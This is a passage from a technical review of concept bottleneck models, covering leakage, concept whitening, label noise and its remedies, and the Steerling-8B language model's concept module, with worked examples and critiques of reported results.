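People can override one of a bottleneck model's concept predictions and have f compute a new answer. Suppose a model with made-up weights classifies birds into three species using three attributes, red breast (r), yellow breast (y) and black wings (b). A photograph shows a male scarlet tanager, which is red with black wings, but the wings are in shadow. The model predicts r = 0.9, y = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

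| Species | Score | With b = 0.2 | Corrected to b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 2r − 2b | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Scarlet tanager | 2r + 2b − 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Goldfinch | 2y + 2b − 2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |

The model first answers "cardinal". After a birdwatcher sets b to 1, it answers "scarlet tanager", with no retraining.

In the x-ray task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Independently trained models benefited most from corrections, since their task predictors had learned from true concept values. One jointly trained model, with a small λ, got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones, so its units evidently encoded something other than the concepts they were named for.

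The bird results make correction look better than it would be in practice. A single crowdworker labelled each photograph, and workers often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked most crows as having black wings, every crow got that label. A full list of correct attributes therefore nearly identifies the species.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in a concept's unit that goes beyond the concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration with handwritten digits. The task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". The true yes/no answers for these concepts are enough to classify 3s and 4s. For the other eight digits, both answers are "no", and half of those digits are odd. If the digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy from these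 answers is 20% + 80%/2 = 60%. Yet models with these two concepts reach high accuracy. Each unit outputs a probability rather than a yes or no, so it can give 0.02 for a 7 and 0.01 for an 8, and f can learn to use the difference.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy above that ceiling, so a digit model with 90% accuracy would have 30 points of leakage. Calculating the ceiling requires knowing the best predictor from the true concepts, which is rarely possible outside toy tasks. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead fits one simple classifier to the true concepts and another to the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the task. If the second classifier does much better, the predicted concepts are leaking. The paper stresses that accurate concepts can leak too, as in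 the digit example, where 0.02 and 0.01 both round to the correct "no".

A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model uses its concepts as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of one number, scored 0.098. An energy-based model scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

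One remedy is to pass only zeros and ones to f. A model can round each probability, or it can draw zeros and ones at random with those probabilities and average the resulting answers. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tests the second option. Passing only zeros and ones leaves little room for hidden information, but it also returns the digit model to near 60%. If the named concepts are not enough for the task, a model without leakage will do badly.

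### Side channels and losses that separate concepts

Developers can add a side channel, a separate path that carries the missing information from the input to the output as unnamed features. Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also carry the named concepts, in which case changing a concept's unit leaves a second copy of that concept unchanged. Fraser had the same worry about transformers, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for leaked information.

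Koh and colleagues suggest regularizing the side channel or training it adversarially. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to predict the concept from the side channel, and the channel learns to make that prediction fail. Penalizing correlation between the channel and the concept units takes less computation, but the channel can still encode the concept. Suppose a channel outputs 0 when the concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present. Its correlation with the concept is zero, but a nonlinear layer can compute its absolute value, which shows exactly whether the concept is present.

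### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, aligned a layer's axes with concepts without using a bottleneck. Their module replaces a normalization layer. It first whitens the activations, centring and rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. It then rotates the result so that examples of concept j have the highest possible average on axis j.

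Whitening matters because activations that are stretched along one axis can make two concepts look alike. Suppose the activations have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and two concepts have average activations (2, 1) and (2, −1). The cosine between them is 3/5 = 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. A 45° rotation then puts each concept on its own axis.

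The concept examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognize scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, and took their concepts from cropped pictures of objects in another dataset. They swapped the module into already trained networks and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all four architectures, rising slightly in two and falling slightly in the other two.

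They also compared whitening with an auxiliary classification loss on the first few coordinates. The table shows, for an 18-layer network, how similar examples of different concepts are, relative to examples of the same concept.

| Layer | Relative similarity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary normalization | 0.94 |
| The same, with a classification loss | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.35 |

The classification loss barely separated the concepts, which fits the earlier observation that it constrains an activation's projection and leaves the rest free.

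Concept whitening, though, uses the concept examples to train only the rotation, and the other weights stay fixed during that step. The labels therefore never train the network to form a concept. They only turn each axis towards where that concept's examples already lie, and in an early layer that direction may not represent the concept. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the "airplane" axis picked out white or grey objects on blue backgrounds.

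Shuffling the values on the "airplane" axis between images hurt the recognition of airfields but had almost no effect on the recognition of bedrooms, which is evidence that the later layers used the axes. But whitening makes every pair of coordinates uncorrelated, and Chen and colleagues concede that this may be too strict for concepts that occur together, such as airplanes and sky.

### Making do with fewer concept labels

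A bottleneck normally needs a label for every concept in every training example, which means 112 per photograph in the bird dataset. If some are missing, the simplest solution is to leave them out of the concept loss. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) removed 90% of the concept labels at random from the ASIA dataset. Task accuracy hardly changed, and concept accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Corrupting labels generally did more harm than removing them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains with 30–70% of the labels missing. In both papers the missing labels were random, so the remaining ones still represented the whole concept.

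Semi-supervised versions infer the missing concept labels. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives an unlabelled image pseudo-labels based on the labelled images with the most similar features, then checks them against a map of where each concept appears in the image. Wrong labels will tend to fall on images that resemble examples of the concept rather than on random images.

Label-free versions use no human concept labels. The approach comes from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a version for chest x-rays:

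1. GPT-4o proposes concepts that might help with the task.
2. A filter drops any concept that is longer than 50 characters, nearly synonymous with a class name or another concept, or absent from the training images.
3. A model that maps images and text into the same space scores how well each image matches each concept.
4. A clustering algorithm splits the scores for each concept into "present" and "absent".

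*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges that its method works best on images that CLIP, the matching model, handles well, and recommends human labels for specialist data such as medical images.

The effect of label errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. In *CI-CBM* (2026), adding random noise as strong as the matching scores reduced accuracy by only about one point on two image datasets. But that noise averages out over many images, while a matching model that confuses two concepts repeats the same error every time, so its errors don't average out.

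Park and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the 112 bird attributes for each species, and its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. (Random yes-or-no labels would match about half the time, so this figure presumably counts mainly the attributes marked as present.) A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels. This is probably because every photograph of a species got the same labels, and consistent but wrong labels can distinguish species about as well as correct ones. Task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the units represent the concepts they are named after.

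### Flipping the labels at random

Random flips destroy that consistency. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues flipped each training label with a fixed probability. They used independent training on CUB and AwA2. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes.

| Labels flipped | CUB, species right | CUB, concepts right | AwA2, animals right | AwA2, concepts right |
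|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the bird model was nearly useless, although it still got 85.4% of the concepts right. Koh and colleagues report an average ratio of present to absent attributes of about 1 to 9, so a model could be right about 90% of the time by always answering "absent". The bird model also got about 16 of the 112 attributes wrong per photograph, up from about 4, and similar species may differ in only a few.

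Flipping the species labels as well made little further difference, so the wrong concept labels caused nearly all of the damage. The drop didn't depend on the type of network. With 40% of labels flipped, a vision transformer fell from 73.7% to 1.7%, and an 18-layer convolutional network fell from 69.1% to 0.9%.

The milder losses on AwA2 probably have to do with the number of photographs per class. CUB has about 30 training photographs of each species. If 40% of the labels for an attribute are flipped, there is about a 14% chance that most of a species' 30 labels are wrong, so even a network that combined the labels perfectly would learn many false attributes. AwA2 has hundreds of photographs per animal, so the majority is almost always right. This can't be the full explanation, because the same calculation predicts hardly any errors on CUB with 20% of labels flipped, yet the network made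 many.

The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the bird concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible because they lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model's accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the others. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have been systematically wrong on the susceptible concepts, perhaps by answering "absent" when the attribute was there. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all susceptible. Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous, and also point to flipped labels drowning out rare concepts.

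When Park and colleagues confined the errors to related attributes, such as different wing colours, the errors did about as much damage as random flips, and slightly more to the concepts at a 40% error rate. In the colour autoencoder, by contrast, labelling some shades of orange as "red" did no visible harm. Confusing similar concepts matters much more for birds because identifying one can depend on the exact colour of its wings.

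### Joint training protects the task but not the concepts

Sequential training collapsed on CUB almost as badly as independent training, and only joint training avoided it. The table compares the three methods with 40% of the labels flipped:

| Training | CUB, species right | CUB, concepts right | AwA2, animals right | AwA2, concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |
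| Sequential | 6.1% | 85.4% | 70.1% | 75.3% |
| Joint | 50.1% | 57.3% | 81.7% | 57.4% |

Joint training let the task loss reshape the concept units. They kept enough information to identify half of the birds, but they predicted the named attributes barely better than coin flips. The bottleneck had become an ordinary hidden layer whose units had misleading names. This may be the worse failure for someone who wants to suppress a concept later, because the task accuracy looks tolerable.

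### What later correction can't repair

Correcting concepts by hand doesn't undo the damage either. Park and colleagues replaced every concept prediction with the true value and measured how often the bird model then named the right species:

| Labels flipped in training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species right, all concepts corrected | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 53.1% |

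When every concept is correct, the remaining errors must come from the task predictor, which learned from flipped labels and put its weight on the wrong attributes. In the model for Le Conte's sparrow, for example, "grey back" lost most of its influence.

At moderate noise, a few corrections can raise accuracy much more if they target the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% of the labels flipped, correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten least certain concepts raised it to 82.0%. With 40% flipped, accuracy reached only 10.7% even after the ten least certain concepts were corrected.

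These figures assume that the person correcting the model is always right. Models trained on noisy labels also lost more accuracy from mistaken corrections than models trained on clean labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes entering 0.9 instead of 1 as a partial safeguard when about one answer in ten is wrong.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

To reduce the effect of wrong labels during training, Park and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. They extend an earlier argument that this works like a penalty on large activations and large final weights, which makes it harder for a network to fit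 individual wrong labels.

| Labels flipped | CUB, ordinary | CUB, SAM | AwA2, ordinary | AwA2, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

SAM helped at every noise level in the table, but on CUB it helped about as much with clean labels as with moderately noisy ones. It raised accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 with 20% of labels flipped and 5.2 with 30% flipped. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 24.0 points and the SAM model's by 24.8, so SAM improved the model without making it noticeably more tolerant of noise. The results are more favourable to SAM on AwA2 and for the vision transformer on CUB, where it raised accuracy with 20% flipped from 31.1% to 47.3%. No method made independent training work on CUB with 40% of labels flipped.

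### Treating labels as preferences

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept loss so that it relies only on a label being better than the model's own guess, not on the label being correct. The idea comes from training language models on pairs of answers, where people mark the one they prefer.

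With the preference loss, the model samples a guess for each concept from its own predicted probability, and training applies the usual classification loss only if the guess differs from the label. If the model gives the label probability p, the usual loss pushes the unit's input with strength 1 − p. The guess differs from the label with probability 1 − p, so the preference loss pushes with an average strength of (1 − p)².

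| Probability given to the label | Usual push | Preference push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that label noise distorts the gradient of this loss less than it distorts the gradient of the usual one. The proof relies on the preference loss having a smaller gradient everywhere, including for correct labels. The table shows that the gradient shrinks least when the model strongly disagrees with the label, and once the model has learned something, those labels are the most likely to be wrong. So the proof doesn't show that the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones.

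The loss also makes predictions more cautious. If a share s of similar examples carries a positive label, the upward and downward pushes on the prediction balance when the predicted probability t satisfies s(1 − t)² = (1 − s)t². For s = 0.9 this gives t = 0.75, whereas the usual loss gives 0.9. Penaloza and colleagues did find that their models expressed more uncertainty, especially on images with part of the bird blocked out.

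The case for the loss therefore rests on the experiments, which used joint training. One experiment altered labels within groups of related attributes on CUB. Concept quality here is the probability that a photograph with the attribute scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Groups altered | Species right, usual loss | Species right, preference loss | Concept quality, usual | Concept quality, preference |
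|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The preference loss almost eliminated the drop in task accuracy, and each pass through the data took about 5% longer. It was much less effective at preserving concept quality, which still fell from 0.95 to 0.70. When the researchers made labels less reliable where the original annotators had been unsure, species accuracy was 79.3% with the preference loss and 73.3% without it. On AwA2, task accuracy at the highest noise level was nearly the same with and without the preference loss.

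Penaloza and colleagues' models lost far less accuracy than Park and colleagues' did, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different training methods and, in these tables, different kinds of error.

### Would optional anchors suffer less?

Wrong labels should reduce task accuracy less in a network with a few anchored directions than in a concept bottleneck. This is an inference, since no study has trained both on the same wrong labels.

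In a bottleneck, all the information the model uses about the input passes through units trained on the labels. By the earlier formula for random flips, flipping 40% of the labels shrinks the gap between the best predictions for present and absent attributes to a fifth of its original size, and in a bottleneck this happens to every concept. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) adds that a weighted-sum task predictor can amplify errors in the concepts with the largest weights. In Park and colleagues' bird model, those concepts degraded most.

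An anchor loss constrains the network far less than a bottleneck does. In the colour transformer, red was assigned one of 64 dimensions, and about one equation in a thousand carried a label. If the labels had been wrong, the network could still have used the other 63 dimensions to predict colours. The bottleneck results support this, since task accuracy fell much less when joint training let the task loss override the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained a model with the concept loss but no bottleneck, and it misidentified 16.2% of the birds, fewer than the ordinary classifier. That comparison used clean labels, though, and repeating it with flipped labels would be an easy and direct test.

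The freedom that protects an anchored network's accuracy would also let it perform normally while the placed direction represented the wrong thing. By contrast, Park and colleagues' independent bottleneck failed visibly. With an optional anchor, the task loss might not reveal the error, so developers would have to check the direction against a small set of carefully labelled examples.

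## Language models trained with a layer of labelled concepts

Concept bottlenecks began with image classifiers that had about a hundred concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 33,732, and its developers labelled an entire pretraining corpus with them. The model appears to be the largest test so far of concept labels in pretraining. According to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, plus 150 billion more in a shorter stage called mid-training. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

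Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, calls itself a "product-focused research company". In June 2026, it introduced Clarity, a product that serves the model to users, so it profits if people believe that interpretability has only minor drawbacks. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the release of the base model's weights, which lets outsiders check some of the results.

### From tags to 33,732 concepts

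No person labelled the training text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the developers produced the labels:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens each, or 256 for mathematics and code.
2. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a language model, wrote 10–15 short tags for each chunk. There were about 14 million different tags.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog", for example. The developers dropped about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
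4. They added about 126 labels from fixed lists, covering tone, references to demographic groups, and eight categories relevant to alignment.
5. They trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million chunks and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the corpus.

Mistral also rated samples of the labels from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted their chunks:

| Labels | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Original tags | 3.62 |
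| Concepts inherited from the tags | 3.50 |
| Concepts assigned by the annotator | 2.94 |

Steerling learned from labels of the last kind. On this scale, 3 means that the concept is moderately present, and 2 means a weak connection or a passing mention. The developers count a score of 2 as a success, and 95.5% of chunks average at least 2. But a passage that mentions biology in passing is not about biology, and a stricter cutoff would give much lower label precision.

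Mistral both wrote the tags and judged them, so it may have been lenient. People who rated tags and inherited concepts on samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, which is some evidence against this. Only Mistral rated the annotator's labels. The annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk, compared with about four inherited from the tags, and the extra concepts may explain part of the drop.

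Label recall is harder to judge. The annotator's training data recorded which concepts a chunk had but never confirmed that any concept was absent, a setting known as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers therefore don't rely on the annotator's precision and recall scores. The annotator's misses are probably systematic, because the same model labelled the whole corpus.

A separate human study tested the concept names. Nine people reviewed 100 concepts, typically with three people per concept, and saw only the words that were unusually common in each concept's chunks. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, they then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72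 or less. The names therefore describe the evidence well, but the study didn't measure how often the annotator assigns them to the right text.

### Splitting the output into concepts

Steerling's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer, which turns the final activation h into a score for every possible token. The module writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

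The known part, k̂, is a sum of learned vectors, one per labelled concept, each multiplied by the model's predicted probability of that concept. The unknown part, û, works the same way with another 101,196 vectors, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. Suppose h = (2, 1), and the only active known concept is "cell biology", with vector (1, 1) and probability 0.9. Then k̂ = (0.9, 0.9). If û = (0.8, 0), the residual is (0.3, 0.1). If the output weights for the word "cell" are (1, 2), its score is 2 + 2 = 4. Of this, 2.7 comes from cell biology, 0.8 from the unknown part and 0.5 from the residual.

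However, this split would be equally exact if the concept vector were meaningless, because the residual always makes up the difference. If we replace (1, 1) with (−1, 0), the known part's contribution becomes negative, the residual's contribution grows to compensate, and the total is still 4. Whether the split tells us anything depends on what training put into each part.

The residual also makes the module much less strict than an image bottleneck, which has no path around the concepts. To keep the model from relying on the residual, the developers randomly switched it off 10% of the time in pretraining and 30% of the time in mid-training. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

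When the developers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. This fits poorly with an earlier account of the project, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which described a module with no residual and reported learning curves that almost overlapped with those of ordinary models. The later experiment tests the effect of the residual more directly, since it changed nothing else.

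### Training the module

The labels apply to whole chunks, so the concept loss uses the earlier formula for coarse labels to compute the probability that a concept appears in at least one of the chunk's masked tokens. A cross-entropy loss compares this probability with the chunk's label. A confident prediction on one token is enough to match a positive label, so the model can learn where in the chunk the concept belongs.

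When a concept has no label, the loss pushes its probability down at every masked token. The formula treats unlabelled concepts as absent, although Ismail and colleagues describe them as "unknown". The module therefore learns to predict whether the annotator would assign a label, which can differ from whether the concept is present.

Two further losses train the unknown part. A reconstruction loss trains it to match what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. An independence loss penalizes covariance between the known and unknown parts, to discourage the unknown part from storing the labelled concepts again. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so this loss could miss a copy like the earlier side channel that outputs +1 or −1 when a concept is present. The developers argue that linear independence is the right condition for dividing up the output scores,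 because the output layer is linear.

Early in training, the model's concept predictions are poor, and the language modelling loss could turn the concept units into general-purpose storage (leakage). The developers therefore start by building k̂ from the true labels instead of the predictions. They always use the labels for the first 15% of pretraining, use them half the time by the midpoint, and phase them out in mid-training, because labels aren't available when the model is in use. This schedule is a compromise between the independent and joint training of image bottlenecks.

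In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing out the true labels during pretraining left capability unchanged but made the concept vectors match their names less well. A judge model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens its vector promoted most. The average rating was about 2.6 out of 5 when the true labels were phased out, and 3.7 when they stayed in use half the time. A concept loss is therefore not enough by itself to keep a concept's vector close in meaning to its name.

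### What scale does to the concepts

The developers trained smaller models of many sizes, fitted curves to four measures of interpretability, and used the curves to forecast Steerling's results. One set of forecasts used only total compute, and the other used the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately.

| Measure | Better | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
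|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of output scores from known and unknown parts | Higher | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Match between vectors and names (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with compute in the small models, both diffusion models and autoregressive ones, which predict the next token. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that increasing model size mainly improved the first two measures, while adding training data mainly improved the match with names. But each measure has a weakness that makes the trend less impressive.

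The concept loss is an average over 33,732 concepts. With eight labels per chunk, the average concept appears in about one chunk in 4,000. A predictor that always gave that frequency would have a loss of about 0.0023, so Steerling's loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of how well it detects concepts. Its score of 96.2% on a ranking test reported by Guide Labs, where guessing would give 50%, is better evidence. But if that figure holds for a concept of average frequency, then for every chunk with the concept, about 150 chunks without it would typically score higher.

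The dependence measure can improve just because a model is wider. It adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of k̂ and every coordinate of û, then divides by d², where d is the number of dimensions. If each coordinate of k̂ has covariance c with the matching coordinate of û and none with the others, the sum is dc² and the measure is proportional to c²/d. Going from the smallest model's 320 dimensions to Steerling's 4,096 would then cut the measure by a factor of about 13 without separating k̂ from û any better. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from the formula.

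Guide Labs also says that Steerling's dependence score was better than predicted. It was better than the forecast from compute but worse than the forecast from parameters and tokens, which fitted the small models more closely. The score then rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after the developers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

The 87.6% share is easy to misread because it includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels, and because it uses absolute values. If the known part added 10 to a score, the unknown part subtracted 10 and the residual added 0.5, the concepts' share would be 98%, even though their contributions cancel out and the final score equals the residual's 0.5. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objects more broadly that training on interpretability signals may only make a model look interpretable.

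### The cost in language modelling

To measure what the module costs, the developers trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without it. The project page for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the result as two lines with the same slope and a small constant gap. The technical report gives no figure for the gap, and its fitted slopes differ. A tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by the following amounts:

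| Model | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

By these figures, the gap shrinks as compute grows, but the developers don't expect this to continue. They attribute the steeper slopes to the smallest models, in which the module is larger than the rest of the network and hurts performance.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the small models' target budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as much as the largest small run, and has no counterpart without the module. So there is decent evidence that the module's performance penalty doesn't grow over a tenfold range of compute in small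 models, but there is no direct comparison at 8 billion parameters.

The results from the small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The best curve predicted 2.61 nats (units of prediction error), and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats, which corresponds to a 12% higher perplexity, is the forecast's error, not the module's effect on the loss.

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, compared with 89% in the smallest model tested. Each known concept needs one vector for detecting it and another for adding it to the output, so the known part takes 2 × 4,096 × 33,732 = 276 million parameters. The unknown part uses a compressed format and adds about 28 million. The developers expect the module's share to fall below 1% in the largest models, but only if the list of concepts stays the same. They also hope to use millions of concepts, and one million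 known concepts in the current format would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as Steerling has in total.

### Benchmarks against ordinary models

The developers compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, all of which used at least twice as much compute. They averaged scores across seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

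| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Steerling's average is 6 points, or about 11%, below the mean of the other six models. This shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but it doesn't isolate the module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. The closest comparison is LLaDA, another diffusion model trained with only about twice the compute. LLaDA's average is 10 points higher than Steerling's, and nearly all of that difference comes from knowledge and mathematics. The two score about the same on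 HellaSwag (70.3 for Steerling and 70.5 for LLaDA).

Some of Steerling's weaknesses have other explanations. Its MMLU score fell by about a quarter during pretraining, which the developers blame on a schedule that masked too many input tokens. The pretraining corpus also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training repaired much of this, raising its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4. After instruction fine-tuning, however, Steerling averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for LLaMA2 and 54.7 for LLaDA.

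### Nobody varied the labels

Steerling is a single data point on how good labels have to be. Its developers ran seven experiments on the model's design, including the masking schedule, the residual and the number of unknown concepts, but none varied the accuracy of the labels or the share of the corpus that had them. Labels with an average rating of 2.94 were good enough to train concept vectors that mostly match their names, but it is unknown whether better labels would have helped or whether 1% as many labels would have been enough.

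The design experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on a few tens of billions of tokens, so testing the labels at that scale seems feasible. One test could remove labels from a growing share of chunks, and another could swap the labels of related concepts, such as biology and medicine.

Chunk labels may have been too coarse for some purposes. After pretraining, the developers tried to make the model write about a chosen concept by adding its vector to the activations. About a third of the concepts they tested never became active in the module, at any strength they tried. In mid-training, they added four short phases on 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens. These phases trained the module to respond to added vectors and the output to favour words typical of the concept.

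In one trial, adding these phases to mid-training raised the strength of the target concept in the text from 1.21 to 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the writing from 0.99 to 1.14. Benchmark scores hardly changed. But the phases introduced new losses along with the finer labels, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The developers attribute the original problem to the model never having been trained with added vectors.

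### An address without a chosen direction

Steerling differs from concept anchoring in ways that limit what we can learn from it about weak supervision. Its labels are coarse and often doubtful, but plentiful. If the annotator assigned eight concepts to each of the corpus's 11 billion chunks, the average concept got about 2.6 million labels, whereas red in the colour autoencoder got about 83.

The developers also didn't choose any directions. Each concept has a numbered slot in the module, and its vector is learned during training. Developers can then look up a concept's vector without searching for it, which is one aim of placement. But they don't know the vector before training, and it will probably differ between runs, so they can't reserve the space around it in advance.

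The concepts also share space. The module has 134,928 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. By the formula used earlier for shared dimensions, that many vectors could fit with every pair's cosine between −0.11 and 0.11. Training doesn't enforce this for the known concepts, though, and the vectors for related concepts such as biology and medicine are probably closer, since they favour many of the same words.

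The module's position matters most for control. It comes after all 32 transformer layers, so the model has done most of its computation before the module identifies a concept. The concept loss trains those layers, but only to make the concept readable at the end. If an earlier layer uses knowledge of biology to work out an answer about something else, the final activation may contain the answer but little information about biology. Removing the biology vector there would make biological words less likely without changing the answer. An anchor in the middle layers could in principle act on the knowledge before the model uses it.

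### Other language models with concept layers

Steerling grew out of smaller models, some by the same researchers. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks from classifiers to generative models, and added an unknown part for whatever the labelled concepts didn't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* lists later versions for protein sequences and for predicting changes in single cells. In 2025, Sun and colleagues built bottlenecks for text, using concepts that ChatGPT proposed for particular tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews or sorting news by topic. All of these models used far fewer concepts than Steerling. A strict bottleneck can work for a narrow task because the concepts that matter are much easier to list, but a general language model seems to need a residual.

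Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), who work outside the company, similarly argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models. They report in their abstract that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. This is useful support because Steerling's benchmarks don't compare equivalent models. It isn't fully independent, since the Steerling developers thank Barbiero for feedback on their own manuscript.

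The theory also sets a stricter standard than Steerling meets. Barbiero and colleagues require that each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user, that the output doesn't change unless the concepts do, and that the user can follow how the concepts combine. Steerling partly addresses the last requirement by using at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token after mid-training. It doesn't meet the second for its labelled concepts, because the unknown part and the residual can change the output while every labelled concept stays fixed.

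## Masking gradients so that a concept is learned in a chosen place

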